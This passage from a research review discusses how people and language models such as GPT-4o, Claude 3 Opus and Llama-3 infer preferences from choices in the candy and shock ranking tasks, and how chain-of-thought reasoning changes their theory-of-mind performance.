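That last result is hard to dismiss as overfitting, because the weight fitted to a single cue affects the order only by determining whether more of that cue counts for or against X. The only other flexibility comes from picking the best of ten cues for each person. However, this analysis used only the absolute criterion, so some of the 21 people may have been following the relative criterion instead. They also did not share a strategy, since five different cues each fitted at least one of them best. In the first report, which compared people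 with both criteria, 15 of the 29 people who fell into a group fitted one of the utility criteria better than any pair of cues.

That report also includes a test of a simpler way to use cues, closer to how someone might actually sort cards, which is to order them by the most important cue and break ties with the next. Most people in the candy version again needed at least four cues. In 2011, Jern and colleagues concluded that this ruled out the feature-based account as psychologically implausible. By 2017, they wrote only that their analyses "do not discredit the feature-based approach" but show its limitations. The later wording suits the evidence better, because the case against cues is strong for candies and weak for shocks. Papers that cite the work can miss this difference. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, for example, credits it with validating the model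 in more complex settings with adults.

### Comparing two choosers

Jern and colleagues' second experiment returned to the case that Newtson couldn't explain. In 1974, Newtson had asked participants which of two people was more ingratiating. Each had chosen to babysit for a professor over going to the beach or filling in for a friend at the library. One might have had two reasons for babysitting, to win the professor's favor and to get some studying done, while the other had only the first.

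The new version replaced the reasons with candies. It used Newtson's six comparisons and added two more, one that varied the number of options and one in which a person chose X on three separate occasions. The 160 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw only one comparison, so 20 people judged each one. They answered "which person do you think likes candy X more?" on a scale from 1 to 8, which has no midpoint.

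In all eight comparisons, the average answer leaned in the direction the model predicts. This was true even for Lee and Rachel, where the two cues conflict and people again leaned towards Rachel (p = .010, one-tailed). The weakest of the eight results had a p-value of .025. Jern and Kemp had reported the experiment earlier using a different test, and the smallest effect in that analysis narrowly missed significance (p = .059).

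The experiment doesn't show whether the model gets the size of these differences right. The model predicts much stronger leanings in some comparisons than in others, but no two comparisons differed significantly after correction for multiple testing.

Jern and Kemp also ran the eight comparisons with shocks, where the model predicts six of them will reverse. They doubled the number of participants to 320 because early results suggested small effects. Four comparisons gave significant results, and three of the other four went in the predicted direction. Answers also varied more than they had for candies. Jern and Kemp suggest that people may find choices between bad things harder to interpret because they encounter them less often, or that shocks may be an odd example and chores would work better.

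### Do observers expect people to maximise utility?

In the second experiment, as in the ranking task, the always-maximising model predicts nearly the same results as the logit rule. Jern and colleagues used a third experiment to tell the two apart.

Each of the eight new comparisons should be a tie if choosers always maximise, but the logit rule predicts a difference in every one. In two of them, the only difference is how many times someone makes the same choice. Other comparisons involve duplicate options, which the rules for the 47 choices had excluded. A maximiser who chooses X over one bag of A will still choose X when a second, identical bag is added as another option.

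Thirty people from Mechanical Turk judged all eight comparisons, this time on a scale from 1 to 7, which let them answer that the evidence was equal. In all eight, the average answer leaned in the direction the logit rule predicts (p < .001 for seven and p = .033 for the eighth). Observers took repeated identical choices as further evidence of a preference, so they weren't assuming that choosers always maximise utility.

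Observers in the third experiment expected choosers to follow their preferences, but not perfectly. Because the choosers were hypothetical, there is no record of how consistently real people choose between such candies, so the experiments can't show that observers expect too much consistency. This complicates Liu and colleagues' use of the paper as evidence that people expect others to be more rational than they really are.

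### Are observers right?

In *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016) had participants watch someone make a series of choices between pairs of invented films, then predict that person's choices among new films. The films were positive or negative, historical or futuristic, and romantic or action-packed. The researchers checked the predictions against the person's later choices.

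When the chooser was a simulated agent that always maximised utility, 50 participants predicted 77% of the new choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the chooser was a real person who had done the task earlier, 49 participants predicted 57% correctly. A choice model trained on the same observations did not do significantly better, at 59%. Real people's choices were less consistent than the simulated agent's, or depended on things about the films other than the three features. Most observers relied mainly on what they had seen the other person choose, but a smaller group predicted that the other person would pick whatever the observers themselves liked.

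In everyday life, observers also have information that the cards left out, such as how quickly someone decides. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows which option someone prefers but reveals little about how strongly, whereas a quick decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests hesitation. Observers in the candy task had to judge the strength of a preference only from what the person took and gave up.

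## Controlled comparison: language models and people on the same 47 choices

In April and May 2024, Liu and colleagues gave the 47 choices to five language models and compared the results with the rankings that Jern and colleagues had collected from people. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't measure how language models perform now.

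### From one ranking to 1,081 comparisons

People had ranked all 47 choices at once with the cards, but GPT-4 Turbo couldn't give a valid answer when asked to do the same. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the choices to every model in pairs, like the two choices in the black candy example. Each model judged all 1,081 possible pairs (47 × 46 / 2).

Each choice earned one point for each comparison it won and half a point for each tie, and its total determined its rank. For example, people ranked choices 5, 11, 34 and 47 in that order, from weakest to strongest evidence about candies. Among these four, if a model judges every pair as people would, choice 47 wins three comparisons, choice 34 wins two, choice 11 wins one and choice 5 wins none, which gives the human order. If the model makes one mistake and judges choice 5 (a single bag, so no real choice) to be stronger evidence than choice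 34 (X over A), then choices 5, 11 and 34 have one win each and tie. The judgments are now circular, since 34 beats 11, 11 beats 5, and 5 beats 34. A model can contradict itself this way because it sees only two choices at a time, whereas a person laying cards out in a line cannot.

Liu and colleagues repeated the set of comparisons 43 times for candies and 42 times for shocks, to match the number of people in the original experiment. They could afford only 5 repetitions for Claude 3 Opus. Each of the other four models made about 184,000 comparisons across two versions of the task and two kinds of prompt. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1, so the same prompt could get different answers on different runs. However, 43 runs of one model are not much like 43 people, who bring different tastes and habits to the task.

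Repetition also makes the final ranking far more reliable than any single answer. Suppose a judge picks the right choice in 70% of pairs and errs at random in the rest. One pass through the 1,081 pairs would give a ranking that correlates at about 0.87 with the correct one, and combining 43 passes would raise the correlation above 0.99. A model can therefore score very well without being dependable on any particular pair. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they combined the runs before computing the correlations. If they did, a low score means that the model either made the same kinds of error on run after run or gave answers that were close to coin flips.

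### Keeping the comparison fair

Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They might also associate black candies with liquorice and predict that fewer people like them. To cancel out such effects, Liu and colleagues shuffled the colours assigned to the items, as well as the order of the two choices, of the bags within each choice and of the candies within each bag. Choice 38 might appear once as a green candy chosen over a red one and a blue one, and another time as a brown candy chosen over a yellow one and a black one. The researchers argue that the shuffling and the switch to pairs also prevent a model from benefiting from any memory of the original study.

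The prompts were based on the instructions given to the human participants. They left out physical details such as the cards, but kept clarifications such as the reminder that nobody could reject all the bags.

Every answer had to be classified as "stronger", "weaker" or "tie". With chain-of-thought prompting, the model classified its own response when the handwritten rules failed, so a response that reasoned well but stated its conclusion unclearly could still count.

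People in the human experiment could give several cards the same rank, but Liu and colleagues discouraged ties in the models' answers to capture small differences. Their example of a zero-shot prompt allows only "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The 13 choices that carry no information about X form 78 pairs in which neither choice is better evidence than the other. Random guesses on these pairs would leave the 13 choices nearly level over many runs, but a model that consistently favors some of them will put them in a definite order, even though the Bayesian model ties them.

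### Agreement with the human rankings

These are the Spearman correlations between each model's ranking and people's mean ranking:

| Model | Candies, zero-shot | Candies, chain-of-thought | Shocks, zero-shot | Shocks, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
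| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Chain-of-thought prompting brought every model closer to people in both versions of the task. For GPT-4o on candies, it raised the correlation with people from 0.65 to 0.97. A typical choice was about 11 places from where people ranked it with zero-shot prompting, and about 3 places away with chain-of-thought prompting. The share of pairs that GPT-4o ranked in the same order as people rose from roughly 73% to roughly 93%.

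The models also did worse on shocks than on candies with both prompts. People agreed with each other less about shocks, which limits how well any model or person could match their average.

Scores of 0.97 and 0.87 are easier to judge against how well a second group of people would match the first. Jern and colleagues didn't run a second group, but the spread of their participants' rankings allows an estimate. A new group of the same size, with equally varied rankings, should produce a mean ranking that correlates with the original at about 0.99 for candies and 0.98 for shocks. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting was almost as good as a new group on candies but clearly worse on shocks, where it ranked a typical choice about 7 places off. A new group would be off by fewer than 3.

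GPT-4o also scores higher than the average participant, whose ranking correlated with the group's mean at 0.90 for candies and 0.76 for shocks. But this comparison favors the model, because its ranking is based on dozens of runs, while each person sorted the cards only once.

The order of the models is less certain than the table suggests. With 47 choices, a correlation of 0.97 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.95 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.92 has an interval of about 0.86 to 0.95. The four larger models may therefore have been about equally good on the candy choices when they reasoned in writing. Their zero-shot scores were also close, and GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B is clearly behind the others. Its zero-shot scores of 0.28 and 0.17 are below 0.3, which Liu and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance, so those two rankings may be unrelated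 to people's rankings.

### Agreement with the Bayesian model

Liu and colleagues also compared the rankings with the absolute and relative utility criteria. With chain-of-thought prompting, the correlations were:

| Ranking | Candies, absolute | Candies, relative | Shocks, absolute | Shocks, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
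| Claude 3 Opus | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The zero-shot correlations were much lower. On candies they ranged from 0.20 to 0.60 across the five models and two criteria, and on shocks from −0.11 to 0.36. (Most of the zero-shot candy rankings were closer to the simpler marginal likelihood criterion than to either of these or to people.)

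Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are very good at this kind of rational inference, and that the models implicitly assume the people they observe are rational. "Rational" means that people tend to choose what they value more, as in the logit choice rule. The chain-of-thought results on candies fit this conclusion well.

We can't tell from the candy results whether a model reasons like people or like the Bayesian model, because people and the Bayesian model rank the candy choices almost identically. If a ranking correlates at 0.97 with people's, and people's correlates at 0.98 with the absolute criterion, the first ranking's correlation with that criterion must be at least about 0.90. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.95 with the criterion therefore adds little information beyond its correlation of 0.97 with people.

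The shock version is more informative because people follow the criteria less closely there. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's shock ranking has a correlation of 0.87 with people's, 0.74 with the relative criterion and 0.68 with the absolute one. On shocks, each model's correlation with people is 0.11 to 0.15 higher than its correlation with the better-fitting criterion. On candies the difference is at most 0.04, and it is zero for Claude 3 Opus, which has a correlation of 0.92 with both people and the relative criterion.

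In the zero-shot condition, the models were also closer to people than to either utility criterion, by 0.03 to 0.05 on candies and 0.14 to 0.20 on shocks, so chain-of-thought prompting is not the cause of this pattern.

### Why models might be closer to people

Ties may account for some of the difference on candies. The absolute criterion ranks the 13 uninformative choices equally, while people rank the single-bag choices below the rest. Breaking this tie lowers a ranking's correlation with the criterion by about 0.01, but breaking it as people did doesn't lower the ranking's correlation with people. The prompt's reminder that a person with one bag "has no choice but to choose it" might well have led the models to rank those choices last. Since the differences on candies are so small, ties may account for most of them.

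The differences on shocks are too large for this explanation. The models may instead have mixed the two criteria. People's mean shock ranking is also a mixture, because some participants followed the absolute criterion and others the relative one. A language model that sometimes used one and sometimes the other would match people's mean better than it matched either criterion alone.

Shared criteria explain only part of the agreement between the models' rankings and people's. If GPT-4o's ranking and people's shared only the relative criterion and otherwise varied independently, they would correlate at about 0.74 × 0.93 = 0.69. If they shared both criteria, in the weighted mixture that best fits the data, the correlation could reach about 0.78. The actual correlation is 0.87, and the other four models exceed their own limits by similar or larger amounts. So the models must have departed from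 both criteria on some of the same choices as people did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may use some of the same heuristics as people, which are shortcuts that give reasonable answers without the full calculation. They leave testing this to future work. They also suggest that language models might capture something about human inference that existing theories miss. If so, psychologists could use the models to improve those theories.

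An obvious candidate for a shared shortcut is the rule that giving up more items means wanting X more. The rule works for candies, but some people seem to have applied it to shocks too. That would explain why they put choice 47, taking one shock instead of four, in the middle of the list when both criteria put it near the bottom. If GPT-4o also put choice 47 in the middle, and its written reasoning mentioned the number of shocks turned down, that would support a shared shortcut. If it put the choice near the bottom, something else must explain its agreement with people. Liu and colleagues report only correlations for the shock version, not the positions of individual choices, so their results don't show which is the case.

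Shortcuts could in principle produce agreement as high as GPT-4o's. The better of Jern and colleagues' two cue regressions reached 0.88 on people's shock rankings. This is only loosely comparable with GPT-4o's 0.87, because the regression had learned its weights from human rankings and each test covered only five choices. Still, it shows that a method can match people's shock rankings about this closely without any model of how people choose.

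### Conflicting figures in the appendix

The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper gives a few correlations for candies that differ from those in the main table. The largest difference is for Llama-3-8B, whose ranking correlates with people's at 0.66 in the main table and 0.92 in the appendix. The appendix figures for this model are identical to those for Llama-3-70B, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The paper's text also gives Llama-3-8B's correlation with the two utility criteria as 0.62, which matches the main table.

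Two smaller discrepancies concern the relative criterion. The main table gives 0.94 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.92 for Claude 3 Opus, but the appendix gives 0.92 and 0.89. If the appendix is right about Claude, then Claude was closer to people than to the relative criterion, not equally close to both, and all five models were closer to people than to either criterion. None of these discrepancies affects the shock results.

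### What about newer models?

No published study appears to have repeated the 47-choice task with models from 2025 or 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus from regular service on January 5, 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Llama models are easier to test again because Meta released their weights for download.

Repeating the comparison with current models could still be informative, mainly about shocks. On candies, GPT-4o already came so close to people that a better model would have little room to improve. On shocks, a stronger model could move towards the Bayesian criteria, which would lower its agreement with people if it stopped making their mistakes. Or it could move closer to people and reproduce more of their departures from the criteria. A single score for agreement with people would not capture this difference,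 so it would be important to report the fit to the criteria as well.

The closest later experiment, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), uses a different task, testing whether language models can infer an agent's preferences from the path it takes. Inverse planning applies inverse decision-making to sequences of actions. The observer assumes that the agent plans its route to get what it wants, and infers its preferences from the route. The researchers built this kind of reasoning into a procedure that uses a language model, and compared that procedure with ordinary zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting.

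With GPT-4o, the procedure's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an optimal model. With either ordinary prompting method, no language model's answers correlated significantly with the optimal model's. In the candy task, by contrast, "Let's think step by step" was enough to bring GPT-4o's correlation with the absolute criterion to 0.95. A language model that does well on choices between bags therefore may not do well when the evidence is a path.

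The researchers had no human data for their task. They argue that their procedure probably matches human intuitions closely, because an earlier study of similar tasks found that people's answers were close to a Bayesian model's. Checking this would require human judgments of the same paths, because a language model's answers can match people's and a Bayesian model's to quite different degrees, as GPT-4o's did on shocks.

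## What step-by-step reasoning changes in the inference

Chain-of-thought prompting brought all five models' rankings of the 47 choices closer to people's, but the improvement alone doesn't show what the models were doing differently. The marginal likelihood criterion, which in effect ranks choices by how surprising they are, offers a clue. Liu and colleagues compared the models' rankings with this criterion too. These are the correlations for candies, alongside those for the absolute utility criterion:

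| Ranking | Absolute, zero-shot | Marginal, zero-shot | Absolute, chain-of-thought | Marginal, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking followed surprise (0.77) more closely than the inferred utility of X (0.59). With written reasoning, it followed utility (0.95) more closely than surprise (0.70). Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus also switched from surprise to utility. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's ranking fitted both about equally. Llama-3-8B's ranking stayed slightly closer to surprise even with written reasoning.

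### Surprising choices and informative ones

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to reason may use marginal likelihood as a simpler proxy for the full inference. The proxy is reasonable because a surprising choice can also be strong evidence of liking the chosen item, as when someone gives up four candies for a single X.

Choices 7 and 34 show where the proxy fails. In choice 7, someone takes {A, X} over {B, X}, {C, X} and {D, X}. An observer who knows nothing about the person's tastes would give each bag a probability of 1 in 4. In choice 34, someone takes {X} over {A}, which had a probability of 1 in 2. Choice 7 is therefore more surprising, but it carries no information about X, because every bag contained X. It suggests only that the person likes A more than B, C or D. People ranked choice 7 far below choice 34.

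A model that reasons in writing will probably list the bags, note that all four contain X, and can then base its answer on that fact. A model that has to answer immediately might respond only to the number of bags the person turned down. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues report no result for this pair, although every model judged it on every run.

The correlations published by Liu and colleagues support the idea that GPT-4o's quick answers tracked surprise. GPT-4o's zero-shot ranking correlates with marginal likelihood at 0.77, and people's ranking does so at 0.76. If the two rankings had nothing else in common, they would correlate at about 0.77 × 0.76 = 0.59, which is only a little below the actual 0.65. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same calculation gives 0.53, but the actual correlation is 0.97. So nearly all the similarity between GPT-4o's ranking and people's that surprise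 doesn't explain appeared only when GPT-4o reasoned in writing.

The likelihood criterion, which favours choices that a lover of X would probably make, gives a similar result. GPT-4o's quick ranking correlated at −0.74 with this criterion, compared with −0.45 after reasoning and −0.51 for people. The quick answers favoured choices that even a lover of X would seldom make, which is what ranking by surprise would produce.

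The electric shock results don't fit this explanation. The models' zero-shot rankings correlated with marginal likelihood at only 0.09 to 0.25, too low to be statistically significant. If zero-shot answers tracked surprise in general, these correlations should have been much higher.

A cruder habit, counting how much the person turned down, might explain both results. With candies, counting looks like tracking surprise, because people seldom turn down a lot for a little. With shocks, turning down four to accept one is the least surprising choice, so a high count no longer indicates a surprising choice. Counting would also produce the same mistake about choices 7 and 34, since the person turned down three bags in choice 7 and one in choice 34. The positions of individual choices in the zero-shot rankings would help to test this explanation, but Liu and colleagues don't give them.

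### Inferring food preferences from a walk

The candy prompts list every option and state what the person took. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Rebekah Gelpí, Eric Xue and William Cunningham used evidence that needs more interpretation. Someone walks through a set of rooms containing a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. Restaurants are nearly always open, but the walker can't be sure that one is open until it comes into view. The walker passes up the Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food.

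If the Japanese restaurant was closed, this walk suits someone who likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the restaurant was open, it doesn't fit any strong preference. GPT-4o had to assign probabilities to 20 hypotheses about the walker's tastes, each starting at 5%.

With the Japanese restaurant closed, GPT-4o gave the correct hypothesis a probability of only 1.2% when asked for its answer alone, lower than the hypothesis's starting probability. A single chain-of-thought prompt raised this to 11.9%. It reached 48.4% when Gelpí and colleagues imposed the inference step by step, by having GPT-4o estimate how likely each possible move would be if a given hypothesis were true and using code outside the model to apply Bayes' rule to the estimates. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, increased confidence that the walker preferred Chinese food, the conclusion one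 would draw from the end of the walk alone.

When the Japanese restaurant was open, the step-by-step procedure gave the Japanese-first hypothesis 0.3%. It put 41.8% on three hypotheses about weak or inconsistent preferences, compared with 28.6% for the single chain-of-thought prompt and 12.6% for the answer-only prompt.

In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues tried ten different walks and seven language models. They also varied how much of the inference they laid out for the model. These are the correlations with an optimal Bayesian model, leaving out Gemma 2, which gave no usable answers in three of the conditions:

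| Model | Answer only | "Think step by step" | Bayesian steps in one prompt | Separate prompts, model applies Bayes' rule | Separate prompts, code applies Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
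| Llama-3-8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

For GPT-4o, a general instruction to think step by step made almost no difference, but telling it which steps to take raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.80. Doing the final calculation in code didn't help further. GPT-4o could therefore do both the estimates and the arithmetic, but unless told to, it didn't consider what a person would have done under each hypothesis about their tastes.

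The weaker models had other difficulties. Llama-3-70B gained little from a list of steps (0.13), much more from separate prompts (0.52), and still more when code did the calculation (0.74). GPT-3.5 became useful only when code did the calculation.

GPT-4o may have needed less guidance on the candy task because its question already asks for a comparison and sets out every option the person had. On the walks, the model must also work out what the walker knew at each point.

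Gelpí and colleagues give another example, which resembles the choices with only one bag. An office worker wants to book a restaurant for a colleague's birthday and has watched the colleague choose food on four occasions. On three of them, the colleague couldn't have what she liked, for instance because she was ill or in a small town with only fast food and doughnuts. The answer-only prompt gave a probability of 62.2% that she liked comfort food, cheap food or simple home cooking, and 4.7% that she liked Thai and Indian food, which was her real preference. The step-by-step procedure gave Thai and Indian food 37.1%. It gave the fast food little weight as evidence because people with almost any tastes would have eaten it there.

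### Weighing evidence and gathering it

An observer in the candy task gets all the evidence at once, but in everyday life people also have to decide what to look at next. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the ability to draw inferences from evidence and the ability to choose what to look at next, using a task about buttons instead of people.

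One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three of them blocked in any round, and then names the one that favours red. Each button starts with a 25% probability of being that one, and each press changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the player presses A and sees red, A's probability rises to 37.5%. If the player sees green, it falls to about 6%, so one green light is much stronger evidence than one red.

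Guiomar and colleagues then split each player's shortfall from perfect play. Inference loss is how much the player's success rate would have improved if a perfect reasoner had made the final decision from the same presses. Sampling loss is the remaining gap, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons. The human data came from 46 people who each played 100 games. These are the average losses in percentage points:

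| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points across eight models, but sampling loss by only 3.0. With little reasoning, the models' average losses must have been about 13.8 points for inference and 8.1 for sampling, so reasoning removed nearly four-fifths of the inference loss and just over a third of the sampling loss. With extended reasoning, the models weighed evidence as well as people did, and in several cases better, but they were still clearly worse at gathering it.

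The gain came largely from combining evidence across rounds. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then shifted to A. With high reasoning effort, the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, moved from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A. With low effort, it stayed near the C pattern to the end. This is a single game, and the match between activity and choice doesn't prove that the activity caused the choice.

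The 47-choice ranking task requires only inference, which is where reasoning helped most in the experiment. But the experiment used buttons, which have no preferences, so it shows that reasoning helps models combine evidence, but not whether it helps them understand a person making choices.

### Tests where more reasoning doesn't help

Other research has found that reasoning can make answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues argued that chain-of-thought prompting can reduce performance on tasks where thinking also makes people perform worse. Several of these researchers also ran the candy comparison.

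*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. They did worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations, although GPT-4o only narrowly beat o3 (0.822 against 0.817). Results were mixed on HiToM, whose stories require tracking up to four levels of belief about belief and include characters who lie to others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.549 on HiToM, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length by default, scored 0.694.

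When Gong and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 0.838 to 0.693. Effort made little difference on the other two sets. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were unusually long, with a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

A limit on output length may explain that peak. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token. Some of the long wrong answers may have been cut off before they finished. This would also help explain why Qwen3-8B's score in reasoning mode rose from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped the model after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It could also account for o3's decline, if the limit counted o3's hidden reasoning.

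Long answers can also go with errors because hard questions produce both. The pattern appears outside theory of mind too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens, on benchmarks that included competition mathematics. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls.

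Shorter reasoning did help in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on HiToM from 0.665 to 0.723 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.525 to 0.647 for Qwen3-32B in its non-reasoning mode. This agrees with the candy results, where models that didn't otherwise reason at length also wrote out a modest amount of reasoning.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave several models standard psychological tests and new variations designed to make a model fail if it had memorised the standard ones. Claude provides the cleanest comparison because it was the only model in which they could switch thinking off. It had a perfect score on the standard false-belief stories with or without thinking. On the 14 new variations, it scored 10 points out of 14 with thinking and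 7 without.

In one variation, a man puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude answered that he believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, noting that he had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. This example fits that conclusion well, but there were only 14 items, and both versions of Claude scored zero on four of them.

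### Do the tasks differ in kind?

Gong and colleagues think social reasoning is a different kind of problem from mathematics because a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, whereas long reasoning about an ambiguous social situation may lead it away from a correct first impression. But their results don't fit this explanation very well. Accuracy fell as reasoning effort increased on HiToM, where the answers follow unambiguously from the story, but barely changed on the more open-ended questions, where ambiguity should have done the most harm.

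A division between social and non-social questions doesn't match other findings either. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent and hurt on some questions about physics and wording. But *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. The candy task has a social subject, but much of it consists of comparing short lists, so it could benefit for the same reason a logic puzzle does.

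The kind of question asked about the other person may matter more. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested models on stories in which a character is sometimes mistaken about where something is and sometimes right. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on characters who were mistaken but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on characters who were right, so its average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning seems to have made o3-mini more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, whether or not this was true. Nobody in the candy task has a mistaken belief, so this error can't arise there.

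Kim and colleagues also used questions about a character searching a home. Some are about what the character is looking for, which is closer to preference inference. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's reported score rose from 39.8% to 56.1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 42.9% to 44.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's and Qwen 2.5 72B's didn't change. Even GPT-4o's gain is doubtful, because its overall score in the table is 56.0%, which is lower than its score on either of the two question types that make up the total.

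One common mistake on these questions looks like a failure to use the options a character rejected. When a character repeatedly saw an object and moved on, models often answered that the character wanted it, although moving on is evidence that the character did not.

Step-by-step reasoning has helped most on tasks where all the evidence is present and the hard part is combining it. It has helped less reliably where a model must keep track of what several people know, or decide for itself which explanations to consider. A split between social and formal reasoning doesn't capture this difference.

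### Three explanations of the gain

Written reasoning may help with the candy choices because it gives the model more computation, makes the model compare alternatives explicitly, or brings up reasoning from textbooks and papers in its training data.

More computation must be part of the story, since a model can't write out a comparison without it. But the amount of computation predicts the gains poorly. In the button game, gpt-oss-20b at high effort used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final inference, yet reasoning improved inference more. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested four reasoning models on questions about unstated practical constraints. Switching thinking on changed their answers a great deal, and not always for the better, since they often applied a constraint after the experimenters had removed it. Raising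 the thinking budget from 256 tokens to 16,384 then made almost no difference. (A budget is only an upper limit, so the models may not have used the extra room.)

There is better evidence that comparing hypotheses explicitly helps. On the restaurant walks, GPT-4o improved when the prompt told it to work out what the walker would do under each hypothesis, but hardly improved when the prompt only told it to think. Kim and colleagues tested the idea more directly. Their method has a model propose four hypotheses about a character's thoughts and weight each by how well it explains the character's actions. When they weighted all the hypotheses equally instead, GPT-4o's scores fell by about 4 points on two benchmarks and stayed the same on a third.

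But the full method lowered accuracy on questions about what a character was looking for in all four models Kim and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 42.9% to 27.6%. By contrast, Gelpí and colleagues' procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy on a version of the same questions from 34.0% to 67.5%. People scored 74.0%. Having a model weigh hypotheses helps little if the hypotheses it proposed are wrong.

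Recall is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues' shuffling makes it unlikely that a model recognised the original 47 choices, but a model could still recall the general lesson that people reveal a preference by what they give up. Models do draw on textbook knowledge when they reason. De Haan and colleagues found remarks such as "this is a classic false belief task" in models' reasoning, including one case where the story had changed and the classic answer was wrong. Recall could also explain why chain-of-thought prompting moves predictions about gambles towards expected value, which is a textbook formula.

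The shock results are evidence that the models were not just recalling a simple rule. A model that applied only the rule that giving up more means wanting more would misjudge preferences about shocks. But reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation with the absolute criterion from 0.24 to 0.68 on shocks, a slightly larger gain than on candies, and the other four models gained 0.25 to 0.36. The models must have adapted the rule to unpleasant items or worked out the answer in some other way.

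An experiment could separate the three explanations by using pairs such as choices 7 and 34, where surprise and evidence disagree. It would need a model that can answer without hidden reasoning, such as one of the Llama models from the original comparison. Each pair would appear under these conditions, as well as with the two original prompts:

| What comes before the answer | Explanation under which it should help most |
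|---|---|
| Long filler with no content | More computation |
| A short prompt asking whether someone indifferent to X would have made each choice | Explicit comparison |
| A statement of the general rule, with no working | Recall |

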